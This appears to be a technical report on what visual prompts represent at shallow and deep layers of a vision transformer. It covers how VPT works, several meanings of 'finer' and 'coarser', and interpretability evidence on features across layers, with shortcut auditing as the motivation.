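# What prompts represent at shallow and deep layers of a vision transformer

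## Vision transformers, layers and visual prompts

A vision transformer is a neural network that processes an image as a sequence of small square patches. It turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers) and updates the vectors through a stack of layers, after which a simple classifier produces an answer. Engineers usually train the network once on a very large set of images and then adapt it to narrower tasks, such as telling bird species apart or grading tissue samples. Visual prompt tuning adapts the network by training only a small classifier and a few extra vectors, called visual prompts, which sit in the sequence beside the image patches. The weights of the pretrained network, called the backbone, stay frozen. Prompts can be added at any layer, which raises the question of whether an early prompt represents something finer or coarser than a late one.

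### Patches, tokens and layers

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer. It adapted the transformer, until then used mainly for text, to images and changed it as little as possible. The smallest model in the paper, ViT-Base (ViT-B), has 12 layers and about 86 million parameters, and much of the work on visual prompts uses it.

In ViT-B/16, a common version, the input is an image of 224 × 224 pixels, divided into a 14 × 14 grid of 196 patches, each 16 × 16 pixels. A learned linear map turns the pixel values of each patch into a vector of width 768, called the patch token. The network adds to it a learned vector called the position embedding, which depends only on the patch's place in the grid. Without it, identical patches in the top left corner and the middle would have identical tokens. A classification token, which corresponds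 to no patch, goes at the front of the sequence, so 197 vectors enter layer 1. After the last layer, the final classifier (the "head") uses only the classification token.

Each layer does two things. The first is self-attention, which moves information between tokens. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, defines attention as a weighted sum. From every token the layer computes three shorter vectors by learned linear maps: a query, a key and a value. To update token $a$, it takes the dot product of $a$'s query with the key of every token $b$, scales the results, and turns them into positive weights that sum to one:

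$$A_{ab} = \frac{\exp(q_a \cdot k_b/\sqrt{d_h})}{\sum_c \exp(q_a \cdot k_c/\sqrt{d_h})}, \qquad \text{output}_a = \sum_b A_{ab}\, v_b .$$

Here $d_h$ is the width of the queries and keys. If the query of a patch on a bird's head matches the keys of the patches on its beak, the values of the beak patches dominate the sum. ViT-B runs 12 of these operations, called attention heads, in parallel in each layer, for a total of 144 in the network. Each attention head has its own maps and $d_h = 64$, and is unrelated to the classifier head. In each layer, another linear map combines the heads' outputs.

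The second operation is a small two-layer network, the MLP, which acts on each token separately. Both operations add their result to what was already there. If $T_{i-1}$ is the whole sequence entering layer $i$, and LN is a rescaling step called layer normalisation, then

$$T'_i = \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(T_{i-1})) + T_{i-1}, \qquad T_i = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(T'_i)) + T'_i ,$$

where MSA is the multi-head attention just described. A token after layer 12 is therefore its starting vector plus everything that the 12 layers added to it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

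A plain ViT keeps the same sequence shape at every layer. ViT-B, for example, has 196 patch tokens of width 768 after both layer 1 and layer 12, and attention in every layer can reach the whole image. In contrast, convolutional networks build locality into each layer, and the Swin transformer, a relative of ViT, merges neighbouring patches as depth increases, so its deeper tokens cover larger areas by design. If a plain ViT's layers do run from fine to coarse, that must come from the learned weights or the repeated mixing of tokens, and it has to be measured.

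### Visual prompt tuning

The standard way to adapt a pretrained network is to retrain all of its weights on the new task, which means storing a full copy of the network for every task. Jia, Tang and colleagues (2022) proposed visual prompt tuning (VPT) as an alternative, in two versions. Write $x_i$ for the classification token after layer $i$, $E_i$ for the 196 patch tokens, $L_i$ for the frozen layer itself and $N$ for the number of layers. VPT-Shallow inserts a set $P$ of $p$ learned vectors once, before layer 1:

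$$[x_1, Z_1, E_1] = L_1([x_0, P, E_0]),$$
$$[x_i, Z_i, E_i] = L_i([x_{i-1}, Z_{i-1}, E_{i-1}]), \quad i = 2, \dots, N.$$

The symbol $Z_i$ stands for whatever the prompts have turned into after layer $i$. They travel up the network like any other token. VPT-Deep gives every layer a set of its own:

$$[x_i, \_\,, E_i] = L_i([x_{i-1}, P_{i-1}, E_{i-1}]), \quad i = 1, \dots, N.$$

The prompt index starts at 0, so $P_0$ enters layer 1 and $P_{11}$ enters layer 12. The blank on the left stands for layer $i$'s outputs for the prompts, which the method discards and replaces with new learned vectors before the next layer. In both versions, the prediction is $\mathrm{Head}(x_N)$.

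Prompts add few parameters. Fifty prompts of width 768 contain 38,400 numbers in VPT-Shallow and, over 12 layers, 460,800 in VPT-Deep, or 0.04% and 0.53% of the backbone's 86 million. They lengthen the sequence from 197 tokens to 247. Training starts the prompts at random values and adjusts them, together with the head, by gradient descent on the classification error. The error signal still has to pass back through all the frozen layers to reach the prompts, so the method mostly saves storage per task and saves much less memory during training.

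On a ViT-B/16 pretrained with labels, VPT-Deep beat full retraining on 20 of 24 classification tasks. On the five fine-grained datasets among these (birds, flowers, dogs and cars), it averaged 89.1% accuracy, against 88.5% for full retraining and 84.6% for VPT-Shallow. When Jia and colleagues left the prompts at their random starting values and trained only the head, the results were about as good as with no prompts, which suggests that the gains come from what the prompts learn. But on a backbone pretrained to fill in masked patches instead of predicting labels, VPT-Deep fell far behind full retraining (36.0% against 59.3% on a group of natural-image tasks), so a finding about prompts in one backbone may well not hold in another.

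Prompts enter after the network has added the position embeddings, so they have no position in the image. Placing them before or after the patch tokens does not change the prediction. A learned prompt can relate to a wing or a corner of the image only through attention, when the tokens there match it.

### Three objects that share one name

"The prompt at layer 9" can refer to three different things, and papers do not always make clear which.

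It can be a *learned prompt*, one of the vectors in $P_8$, stored on disk after training. It is the same for every image, so it contains no information about a particular bird. If it stands for a concept at all, it does so by affecting the tokens around it.

It can also be a *prompt state*, such as one of the vectors in $Z_9$ in VPT-Shallow. From layer 1 on, a state depends on the image because attention has mixed patch values into it. By the residual equation, a state in $Z_9$ equals the learned prompt plus the additions from nine layers. Two photographs therefore give different states from the same stored parameter.

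A prompt can also be a *generated prompt*, which the system computes afresh from each image. The survey *Prompt-based Adaptation in Large-scale Vision Models* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats generated prompts as a separate family, on the grounds that a learned prompt is fixed and cannot adjust to differences between images. It also sets aside methods that alter the pixels of the input, which many papers call visual prompts too. This report covers only prompts in the token sequence. Usually a small extra network produces the prompt vectors. In Interpretable Visual Prompt Tuning (IVPT), introduced in *Exploring Interpretability for Visual Prompt Tuning with Cross-layer Concepts* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), each prompt is a weighted average of the patch tokens in one region of the image.

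The three differ in whether anything carries over from one layer to the next. In VPT-Shallow, the prompts carry over, so the third prompt at layer 9 is the third prompt at layer 8 after one more update. VPT-Deep instead uses new prompts at each layer, with nothing carried over. Zhou, Chen and Huang (2024), in *iVPT* (a different method from IVPT, despite the name), describe these new prompts as "isolated" from the previous layer's. *Semantic Hierarchical Prompt Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2024) also faults VPT-Deep for neglecting semantic connections between layers.

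Shuffling the fifty prompts at layer 5 does not change the classification token or patch tokens that leave the layer, because attention sums over the prompts in any order and the method discards their outputs. So "prompt 7 at layer 5" and "prompt 7 at layer 6" share only a number. A deep prompt also doesn't need a query. Jia and colleagues note that adding the prompts directly to the lists of keys and values at test time gives an equivalent model.

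Although each layer has its own set of prompts, the layers are not independent. The changes that layer 5's prompts make to the patch tokens stay in the residual stream and reach layer 6. One error signal also trains all 12 sets together, so they can adapt to one another. *Progressive Visual Prompt Learning with Contrastive Feature Re-formation* (2023) attributes unstable training to the "independent learning of prompts in each layer", but "independent" here can only mean that no direct link joins one set to the next.

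Several later methods link each layer's prompts to those of the previous layer. Some keep the prompt outputs and build on them, but Zhou and colleagues object that this lets irrelevant image content into the prompts. Their method instead adds a learned mixture of the previous layer's learned prompts to each layer's learned prompts, so the link does not depend on the image.

Jia and colleagues inserted a single shared set of prompts at all 12 layers, and it did slightly better than the usual separate set for each layer. If shallow layers required fine content and deep layers coarse content, sharing should have reduced accuracy. The evidence against each depth needing its own kind of prompt is weaker than it looks, though, because every layer has its own key and value maps, so the same stored vector may have quite different effects at layer 2 and at layer 11.

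These differences limit what an explanation across layers can mean. One might claim, for example, that a prompt for feather texture at layer 9 of 12 becomes part of a prompt for the whole wing at layer 12. In VPT-Shallow, one can check this by following the prompt states from layer to layer. For the learned prompts in VPT-Deep, the claim has no literal meaning, because no prompt at layer 9 becomes a prompt at layer 12, and one can only compare the two sets as populations. For generated prompts, the answer depends on whether the method supplies a correspondence between layers. IVPT does, but its designers built in that link by training a component to group finer prompts under coarser ones.

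Evidence about one kind of prompt doesn't always apply to another. If states at layer 12 look coarser than states at layer 3, that might only reflect what the frozen backbone does to any token that passes through it. The difference would then be weak evidence of how training changed the prompts.

### The question, and why an auditor would ask it

The question is whether prompts at early layers of a vision transformer represent finer or coarser concepts than prompts at late layers, or whether there is no consistent order. Wang and colleagues describe shallow prompts as fine and specific, and deep ones as coarse and high-level. However, they use prompts only in the last four layers, so in a 12-layer backbone their "shallow" prompts begin at layer 9. To answer the question, one has to specify the kind of prompt, the layers compared and what "fine" means. One also has to separate a trend in the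 prompts from any trend that the backbone would show without them.

Knowing what prompts represent is of most practical interest to people who have to check an adapted model before someone relies on it. Xiao and colleagues list uses of prompt-based adaptation in medical imaging, driving and factory inspection. A common worry in such settings is that the model relies on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't what the task is about. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) frames the audit of a finished vision model around which shortcut features it uses and where in the image they appear. Prompts with a known meaning and region would help identify both.

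A recent case shows why accuracy figures are not enough. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (Muhumuza and Kalenzi, 2026) examined all 144 attention heads of a ViT-B/16 on 200 chest X-rays. In 123 of the images, one head in layer 8 put far more attention on the top left corner, where hospitals stamp text, than on the lungs. Digitally painting over the corner shifted some of the attention back to the lungs in those images but not in the others. Retraining all 12 layers on X-rays removed the pattern from only 2 of the 123 images. Yet disabling the head in a separately trained X-ray classifier changed only 10 of 200 predictions, and predictions changed about as often for images without the pattern as for images with it.

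Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that other parts of the network carry the same information, so the model still has it after one head is removed. The result is equally consistent with a classifier that does not use what the head detects, and disabling two more suspect heads did not show which explanation is correct. Either way, testing outputs alone would not have revealed the head. Prompt tuning freezes the backbone, so the weights of a head like this one would not change, but the prompts could strengthen or weaken its influence.

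Some evidence suggests that prompts mostly use concepts the backbone has already learned. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024) studied prompts added to CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text. They found that concepts already present in the unadapted model could explain most of the gain in accuracy, and that adaptation mainly changed which concepts counted towards which class. If this holds more widely, an auditor should expect few new concepts in the prompts and should ask which existing ones they use, and at what depth.

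Depth matters because inspecting prompts takes time, and a 12-layer model with VPT-Deep and 50 prompts per layer has 600 of them. If shallow prompts reliably represented small local details, someone looking for the influence of a printed stamp could start at layer 1 and perhaps stop early. But if that rule is wrong, they could miss the influence and wrongly conclude that the stamp has no effect. The X-ray case gives some reason for caution, since the head that responded to a few characters in a corner was in layer 8 of 12.

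## Four meanings of "finer" and "coarser"

Papers on vision networks use "fine" and "coarse" in several senses, and a network can become finer with depth in one sense while becoming coarser in another. Wang and colleagues call IVPT's shallow prompts fine and its deep prompts coarse, and by a fine concept they mainly mean a small piece of an object. *B-CNN* (Zhu and Bain, 2017) describes a convolutional network in which lower layers give coarser predictions and higher layers give finer ones, where a finer prediction is a narrower class, such as "mouse" rather than "small mammal".

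Two other papers use "granularity" in different senses. *Dynamic Granularity Matters* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) uses it for the size of the image patches (16, 8 or 4 pixels across), which is unrelated to depth. *Deep Models, Shallow Alignment* (Du, Dai and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the level of "visual abstraction and spatial aggregation". Under that definition, a layer could count as coarse because its features cover more of the image, because they are more abstract, or both.

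"Finer" and "coarser" can refer to spatial extent, part versus whole, category level or level of abstraction. One can measure each of these at every layer. Here, a "feature" is any quantity in a layer that is high for some images or patches and low for others, such as the output of one neuron or the match to one concept prototype.

### Spatial extent

In the spatial sense, a concept is fine if it covers few patches. Suppose layer $i$ has $m_i$ features, and feature $k$ is active on a region $R_k(x)$ of the $n$ patches in image $x$. Over a set of images $X$, the mean region area is

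$$\mathrm{Area}_i = \frac{1}{|X|\,m_i}\sum_{x\in X}\sum_{k=1}^{m_i}\frac{|R_k(x)|}{n}.$$

This measure can mislead when a method assigns every patch to exactly one feature, because the areas then add up to the whole image and the mean is $1/m_i$, whatever the network has learned. IVPT assigns patches this way, with 17, 14, 11 and 8 prototypes (including background) in its last four layers, so its mean area must rise from 5.9% to 12.5%. A better measure for such methods is the average size of the region that a randomly chosen patch belongs to, $\sum_k (|R_k|/n)^2$, which grows when one region dominates. But it still can't fall below $1/m_i$, so a fair comparison needs the same number of features at each layer.

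Du and colleagues mention two existing measures of spatial aggregation. Attention distance is the average distance between a patch and the patches it attends to, and the effective receptive field is the part of the image that noticeably influences a token. Both describe where information comes from, which may differ from the area a concept covers. For example, a token could encode whether one patch contains an edge using information from the whole image. Attention distance also needs a starting position on the grid, which a visual prompt doesn't have.

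### Part or whole

A beak is finer than a bird because it is a part of one. Area can't establish this, since a beak may fill a third of a close-up while a distant bird covers two patches. One needs images in which people have outlined the objects and their parts. The usual measure of overlap between a region $R$ and an outline $M$ is intersection over union, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for none:

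$$\mathrm{IoU}(R,M)=\frac{|R\cap M|}{|R\cup M|}.$$

With $O$ for the whole object and $P_j$ for its parts, a region's score is

$$\mathrm{Whole}(R)=\mathrm{IoU}(R,O)-\max_j \mathrm{IoU}(R,P_j),$$

averaged over all regions at a layer. A positive score means that the region fits the object better than it fits any single part. It is worth reporting the two terms separately as well, because a patch of sky matches neither and scores zero.

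Few datasets have suitable annotations. Of those that Wang and colleagues use, PartImageNet and PASCAL-Part annotate object parts, while the bird dataset CUB-200-2011 marks only points on 15 body parts. These points are enough to count how many different parts fall inside a region. The consistency and stability scores reported for IVPT instead measure whether a prototype keeps marking the same part.

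### Category level

Categories form a tree of kinds. A Cactus Wren is a kind of bird, and a bird is a kind of animal. A concept is fine in this sense if it is narrow. ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, a database of English words. *Hypernym Bias* (Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin, 2025) notes that WordNet records kinds (a bulldog is a kind of dog) separately from parts (a wheel is part of a car).

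One way to measure category level is to find the node of the tree that best matches each feature. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, get their features from a sparse autoencoder, a model that rewrites a layer's vectors as a few active features out of many. They take the set $C_k$ of classes that activate feature $k$ and find $h_k$, the smallest WordNet group that contains them all. If $L(h_k)$ is the set of ImageNet classes in that group, then

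$$\mathrm{Height}_k=\frac{1}{|C_k|}\sum_{\omega\in C_k}\mathrm{dist}(\omega,h_k),\qquad \mathrm{Coverage}_k=\frac{|C_k|}{|L(h_k)|},$$

where dist counts the steps up the tree from class $\omega$ to $h_k$. A height of 0 means that the feature responds to a single class, and a large height means that its group is broad. Coverage shows whether the feature really matches the group. One of their features responded to seven bird species with a coverage of 0.119, so the smallest group containing all seven has about 59 classes and the feature misses most of them.

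A single stray class can push $h_k$ far up the tree, as Olson and colleagues acknowledge. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses a measure that is less sensitive to this. It takes the 16 images that activate a feature most, finds the depth of the lowest common ancestor of each pair in a taxonomy of species, and averages over the pairs. One stray image then affects only 15 of the 120 pairs. Depth counts down from the root, so finer concepts have larger depths but smaller heights.

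The other way is to train a simple linear classifier, called a probe, on each layer's output and compare its accuracy on broad and narrow labels. Raw accuracy is misleading here, because broad labels are easier to guess. Malashin and colleagues divide ImageNet's 1,000 classes into groups of 522 artefacts, 398 animals and 80 others. Picking a class at random gives the right group about 44% of the time and the right class 0.1% of the time. They correct for guessing when they follow accuracy over the course of training. If layers replace training epochs, their formula becomes

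$$G_i(\mathcal{X})=\frac{A_i(\mathcal{X})-B(\mathcal{X})}{A_{\max}(\mathcal{X})-B(\mathcal{X})},$$

where $A_i(\mathcal{X})$ is the probe's accuracy at layer $i$ on label set $\mathcal{X}$, $B$ is the accuracy of guessing and $A_{\max}$ is the accuracy at the best layer. A layer is coarse by category if $G_i$ is high for broad labels and low for narrow ones.

Malashin and colleagues also use a control worth copying. They sort the classes at random into three groups of the same sizes as the real groups. Their ViT-B/16 reached 75.6% accuracy on the 1,000 classes, 86.3% on the random groups and 97.1% on the real ones. About half of the apparent advantage on broad categories therefore came from having three labels instead of 1,000.

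### Level of abstraction

The last sense orders concepts from colour through texture and part to object, and authors who use it usually call the low end fine. One can label every feature at a layer and compute the share $s_i(c)$ with each label $c$. If a single number is useful, one can rank colour as 1, texture as 2, part as 3 and object as 4, and take the average:

$$\mathrm{Abstraction}_i=\sum_c \mathrm{rank}(c)\,s_i(c).$$

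*From Colors to Classes* (2025) computes such shares for the neurons of several vision transformers and finds mostly colours in early layers and objects in later ones. Some of its other labels, such as "activities" and "places and buildings", have no obvious rank, so the shares are more informative than the average.

A low-level concept can cover a large area, as when blue sky fills half a photograph. It can also span many categories. A feature for green might respond to frogs, leaves and buses, whose smallest common group lies near the root of WordNet. *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues, 2017) found that classes from different groups often share colour features. Such a feature is fine by abstraction but coarse by height in the category tree, although its low coverage would show that it doesn't represent a category.

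### One bird at three depths

Every number in this table is invented to show how the measures behave. The photograph shows a Cactus Wren that occupies 60 of the 196 patches in a 12-layer ViT-B/16. The regions come from this one image, while the accuracies and feature labels describe each layer over a whole test set.

| Invented example | Layer 2 of 12 | Layer 7 of 12 | Layer 12 of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
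| Typical region | Speckles on the breast | Wing | Whole bird |
| Patches covered | 4 (2%) | 14 (7%) | 56 (29%) |
| IoU with best-matching part | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| IoU with whole bird | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy, animal or artefact | 80% | 92% | 98% |
| Accuracy, 200 bird species | 5% | 35% | 85% |
| Features labelled colour / texture / part / object | 50 / 40 / 10 / 0% | 15 / 35 / 40 / 10% | 5 / 10 / 25 / 60% |

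The representation gets spatially coarser with depth, as the typical region grows from 2% to 29% of the image. The average abstraction rank also rises, from 1.6 to 3.4. On the part-or-whole measure, the region at layer 7 is clearly a part and the one at layer 12 is clearly a whole, but the speckles at layer 2 are too small to match either well.

The representation gets finer with depth in terms of category level. Guessing would give 50% accuracy on animals versus artefacts and 0.5% on species. Layer 2 achieves 63% of the best gain over guessing on animals versus artefacts, but only 5% of the best gain on species. By layer 12 both are at 100%, so the coarse distinction improves along with the fine one.

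"Fine to coarse" and "coarse to fine" can both be true of one network, because area is the number of patches a concept covers in an image, while category level depends on how many kinds of thing the concept applies to. "Cactus Wren" covers more of this photograph than "speckled" does, but applies to far fewer photographs. A prompt at layer 12 that helped to pick out Cactus Wrens would be coarse by area and fine by category.

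### Which senses published claims use

IVPT's claim is mainly about parts and wholes, since its training encourages the regions of several shallow prompts to add up to the region of one deep prompt. Wang and colleagues also call the shallow prompts "low-level", a claim about abstraction that needs separate evidence, because merging a wing tip into a wing produces a larger region that is still a part. *LSA-PAST* (2026) combines extent with abstraction when it describes layers 1–4 of vision transformers as holding localised "fine-grained appearance cues" such as colour and texture.

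Work on class hierarchies often uses the category sense and reports the opposite order. Alsallakh and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features at each layer of a convolutional network. They scored it by group-level recall, the share of a group's images that the classifier places anywhere in that group. Mistaking one bird for another therefore still counts as correct. Early layers separated broad groups almost as well as the output layer, but narrow groups needed deeper layers. But group-level recall does not correct for guessing, and guessing favours large groups.

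Malashin and colleagues looked for the same pattern and didn't find it. In a ResNet-50, another convolutional network, probes on higher layers did better on both broad and narrow labels, and no intermediate layer matched them on broad labels. They did find that networks learn broad categories earlier in training. The ResNet-50 needed 6 epochs to reach 95% of its best accuracy on the three real groups and 64 epochs on the random ones, and a ViT-B/16 also learned the real groups faster. "Coarse first" may therefore describe the order of learning during training but not the order of layers.

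The two category measures can also disagree. Using the tree, Olson and colleagues found that features for whole groups became more common late in DINOv2, a 40-layer vision transformer. At layer 36, they found 90 features that each covered every class in a group of several classes, such as whales or warships. A layer can contain enough information to separate animals from artefacts without any single feature that represents a broad group.

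Many systems, including Zhu and Bain's, impose an order by design, so they are weak evidence about what networks do on their own. *HCL-FF* (2026) gives deeper layers finer targets, and accuracy on finer labels improves with depth. Two comparison methods trained shallow layers on the full list of classes. They did worse than HCL-FF on broad groups but were sometimes more accurate on narrow classes in the early layers, so the order evidently depends on the training targets.

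One of these systems, *TransHP* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2023), uses prompts. It trains a set of prompts to represent coarse classes, such as "fish", and inserts them at an intermediate layer of a vision transformer, with broader categories closer to the input. The network predicts the coarse class at that layer and uses the matching prompt to help choose the fine class. In a goldfish example, attention in the last layer concentrates on the face and crown after the "fish" prompt, whereas an ordinary ViT attends to the whole body. Both the category and the attended area narrow with depth here, unlike in the invented wren example. But the method trains the rest of the network as well as the prompts, and the attention maps are selected examples.

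In *Visually Consistent Hierarchical Image Classification*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2024) do the reverse. Their vision transformer groups small segments into larger ones and learns narrow labels at early stages and broad labels at late ones. They reason that telling two hummingbirds apart requires details such as the beak, while recognising a bird requires its whole body. On aircraft images, this order got the maker, family and model all correct 82.66% of the time, against 82.01% for the opposite order. The difference is small and comes from one dataset, but it seems that a network can learn either order about equally well when trained to. The result doesn't show which order, if any, appears in a frozen backbone that wasn't trained to follow one.

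## What image features encode from the first layer to the last

Prompts act on features that the backbone has already learned. In ordinary vision transformers, the best-supported trend is that features become more abstract with depth. Early layers respond mostly to colours, lines and textures, and late layers mostly to objects. There is less evidence on how much of the image features cover at different depths, and conflicting evidence on which depths encode broad or narrow categories.

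### Labelling neurons with words

In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues labelled neurons in four 12-layer ViTs of the same size but with different training. The supervised model learned from labelled images, DINOv2 from unlabelled images, CLIP from images with captions, and a masked autoencoder (MAE) by filling in hidden patches. In each layer, they examined the 768 outputs of the MLP.

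They used a method called CLIP-Dissect, which relies on a separate CLIP model to measure how well any word fits any image. They ran 113,305 images through each ViT and noted which ones activated each neuron most. They then searched a list of 20,000 common English words for the one that best fitted those images. The score of word $c$ for neuron $k$ is

$$\mathrm{score}(c,k)=\sum_{x}\log\bigl[1+p(x\in B_k)\,(p(c\mid x)-1)\bigr]-\lambda\log p(c).$$

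Here $B_k$ is the set of images that activate the neuron most, and $p(c\mid x)$ is how well the word fits image $x$. Only images in the set contribute to the sum, and they lower the score if the word fits them badly. The last term, with weight $\lambda$, penalises words that fit most images, so that a word like "picture" isn't chosen for every neuron.

This procedure labels every neuron, even those with no clear meaning, so the researchers kept only neurons that scored above their layer's average. This left between 309 and 331 per layer, depending on the model. They sorted the remaining 1,450 words into categories with help from two chatbots.

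Colours are the main category in layer 1 of all four models and have almost vanished by layer 12. In layer 1 of the supervised model, for example, 19 neurons have the label "green". Textures and materials are most common in the early and middle layers. Objects, animals and plants start with a small share and dominate the late layers. The labels become more varied, from fewer than 100 different words in early layers to about twice as many in late ones.

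The word list can't explain the colour labels in early layers, since only 45 of its 1,450 words name a colour. But it might explain part of the trend in later layers. Objects, machines and natural things account for 703 of the words, so labels picked at random would fall into those groups about half the time. The researchers also took a measurement that doesn't depend on words, using a model trained on human ratings to score how complex each neuron's five top images look. Complexity rose steadily with depth in three of the ViTs, but in DINOv2 it peaked in the middle layers and dipped before rising again at the end.

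CLIP-Dissect matches words to whole images, so it can mislabel neurons in early layers. If a neuron detects a corner inside one patch, its top images may have little else in common, and the method may label it with whatever colour they happen to share. The cut-off uses each layer's own average, which keeps a similar number of neurons in every layer and hides any difference in how easy the layers are to interpret.

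### Annotating features by hand

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) relies on people to label features and covers a supervised ViT, DINOv2 and CLIP. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so the study trains a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at each layer to separate them:

$$z=\mathrm{TopK}\bigl(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x-b)\bigr),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z+b .$$

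The input $x$ is one token's vector, and $z$ lists how active each feature is. TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the two matrices and $b$ so that the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is close to $x$.

Annotators labelled each feature by looking at the images, patches and ImageNet classes that activated it most. The patches matter most in early layers, where many features are active on only a few patches of an image, sometimes just one. The annotators described 200 features per layer across 11 layers (numbered 0 to 10 in the paper) in three models, or about 6,600 features in total. They put these into 11 categories, including line, colour, texture, object, position and "uninterpretable".

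The supervised model's features progress from colours and lines to objects, and those of DINOv2 and CLIP follow a similar pattern. One feature in layer 0 detects L-shaped corners, but only when the corner fits inside a single patch. A feature in layer 5 responds to the foreheads of many different animals. This study and *From Colors to Classes* agree despite using different units and labelling methods, which makes the trend towards abstraction fairly convincing.

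In a blind test of interpretability, the middle layers generally scored lower than those at either end of the network. Raters saw 640 displays per layer, some for sparse-autoencoder features and some for single neurons, and judged whether each had a clear meaning. Both the researchers and 16 people from outside the field found the features clearer than the neurons at every layer. Some middle-layer features responded to vanishing points or to the gap between two objects. If a prompt in these layers is hard to describe, the reason may be that the backbone's own features there are also hard to interpret.

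The annotations can't show whether parts come before wholes, because the "object" category includes both a dog and a dog's nose. For some images, the study also traces which features contribute most to the predicted class. It uses gradients to estimate each feature's effect on later ones and keeps the top three per layer. For a Granny Smith apple, these features respond to green in layers 0 to 5, round shapes from layer 6, round fruit by layer 8 and Granny Smiths from layer 9. The sequence is less tidy for a tabby cat, because a whisker feature is already important in layer 2, though it may be responding to thin lines.

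An intervention confirmed that the model uses some of these late features. In ImageNet, freight cars often have graffiti on them, and a graffiti feature in layer 9 contributes to the "freight car" prediction. Turning off one misleading feature like this for each of seven classes made the model better at telling real members of a class from images that contained only the misleading cue. Its score on this task rose from 0.854 to 0.904, where 1 is perfect, and its overall accuracy fell by only 0.1 percentage points.

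### Several questions about the same images

Another way to study abstraction is to keep the images fixed and probe each layer for different properties. *Reading Between the Layers* (Karki, Vázquez and Kementchedjhieva, 2026) did this with pictures of printed words. In a CLIP model with about a billion parameters, probes could identify letters in early layers, while accuracy on grammar peaked at intermediate depths. The paper tested for meaning by training a classifier on photographs of objects and testing it on pictures of the objects' printed names, and the reverse. This began to work noticeably only after 90% of the network's depth. DINOv2 and MAE models of the same size barely linked the words to the objects at any layer, so this link seems to depend on how the model was trained.

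*Understanding Geometric Representations in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers via Subspace Intervention* (2026) probed DINOv2's features for three properties of photographed indoor scenes: the direction surfaces face, their distance from the camera, and which object each point belongs to. Accuracy peaked at layer 18 for surface direction, layer 21 for distance, and layer 24, near the output, for object membership. In MAE and iBOT, two other self-supervised models, accuracy for surface direction also peaked early, but the other two peaks were not clearly separated.

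Other work on geometry finds different patterns across layers. *From Edges to Depth* (2026) reports that distance is easiest to read at layer 8 of 12 in a pretrained ViT. *Last-Layer-Centric Feature Recombination* (2026) reports that in DINOv3-L, distance becomes steadily easier to read through to the last layer. However, that study fitted a separate regression to each of 100 images, which is a looser test than testing one probe on new images.

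Probes can also succeed by relying on superficial cues. In *From Edges to Depth*, the best probe's distance estimates were off by 0.88 metres on average, but a probe on a ViT with random weights was off by only about 1.07 metres, probably because position in the image predicts distance fairly well. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) trained probes to tell objects from background. Probes on early layers did fairly well on natural photographs but were close to chance on synthetic test images, so they had probably learned superficial cues. For most models, probes on the middle layers did best.

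### How much of the image a feature covers

According to Du and colleagues, the influential early paper *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021) found that the lower layers of a ViT already take in a lot of information from across the image, whereas convolutional networks build up to this gradually. This is compatible with the very local early features in the hand annotations, because a token can use information from the whole image and still describe a single patch.

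Du and colleagues add indirect evidence that early patch tokens are local. They used features from different layers to match recordings of people's brain activity to the images those people were viewing. With an early layer of InternViT, a large vision transformer, accuracy was 15.6 percentage points higher using only the central quarter of the patches than using all of them. The advantage shrank with depth and disappeared in the deepest layers. They conclude that attention gradually spreads information about the main object, which is usually central, to all the patches.

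The sparse-autoencoder study found a similar pattern in features that respond to position. Those in early layers are active on particular rows, columns or patches, and those in later layers are active on broader areas.

Features do not get coarser with depth by every measure. *CoME-VL* (Deria, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that in both DINOv3 and SigLIP2, which like CLIP is trained on images and text, activity spreads widely over the image in early layers and concentrates on fewer places in late ones. Based on attention maps, the paper describes DINOv3 as focusing on whole objects from the start and SigLIP2 as diffuse at first. Elsewhere it describes the two models in nearly the opposite way, so its comparison is weak evidence about either one.

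Features probably go from covering single patches to covering larger regions over the early layers, but none of the work above measures region area at every layer with a fixed number of features. In late layers, the area is harder to define because patches can contain information about objects they don't show.

### Whether broad categories come first

Convolutional networks provide the clearest evidence that features encode broad categories before specific classes. In *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks*, Doimo, Ansuini and colleagues (2020) passed 90,000 images from 300 ImageNet classes through the 152-layer network ResNet-152 and checked which images had similar representations at each layer. Images first grouped by broad attributes and separated into single classes only near the output. From layer 142 to the end, the share of an image's nearest neighbours that belonged to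 its own class rose from 10% to 72%.

To test directly whether broad or narrow labels become readable first in a vision transformer, one would train probes for both on the same images at every layer and correct for guessing. *The LLM Bottleneck* (2025) comes close, training a separate classifier for each level of a bird taxonomy and a plant taxonomy. But it does this only at the output of the vision encoder and at later stages of a vision-language model, so it can't show which level became readable first.

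The less direct evidence for ViTs is mixed. In *Beyond Scalars* (2024), Vielhaben, Bareeva and colleagues clustered similar patch tokens in four 12-layer models and compared the clusters with ImageNet labels. At layer 6, the clusters corresponded to structures, shapes and object parts, but didn't yet match broad WordNet categories. In CLIP, DINO and MAE, they matched the 1,000 narrow classes much more closely at layer 7, so a separate stage with only broad categories seems unlikely. However, the researchers judged the broad categories by eye, and each patch inherited its image's label, so a patch of grass could count as "animal".

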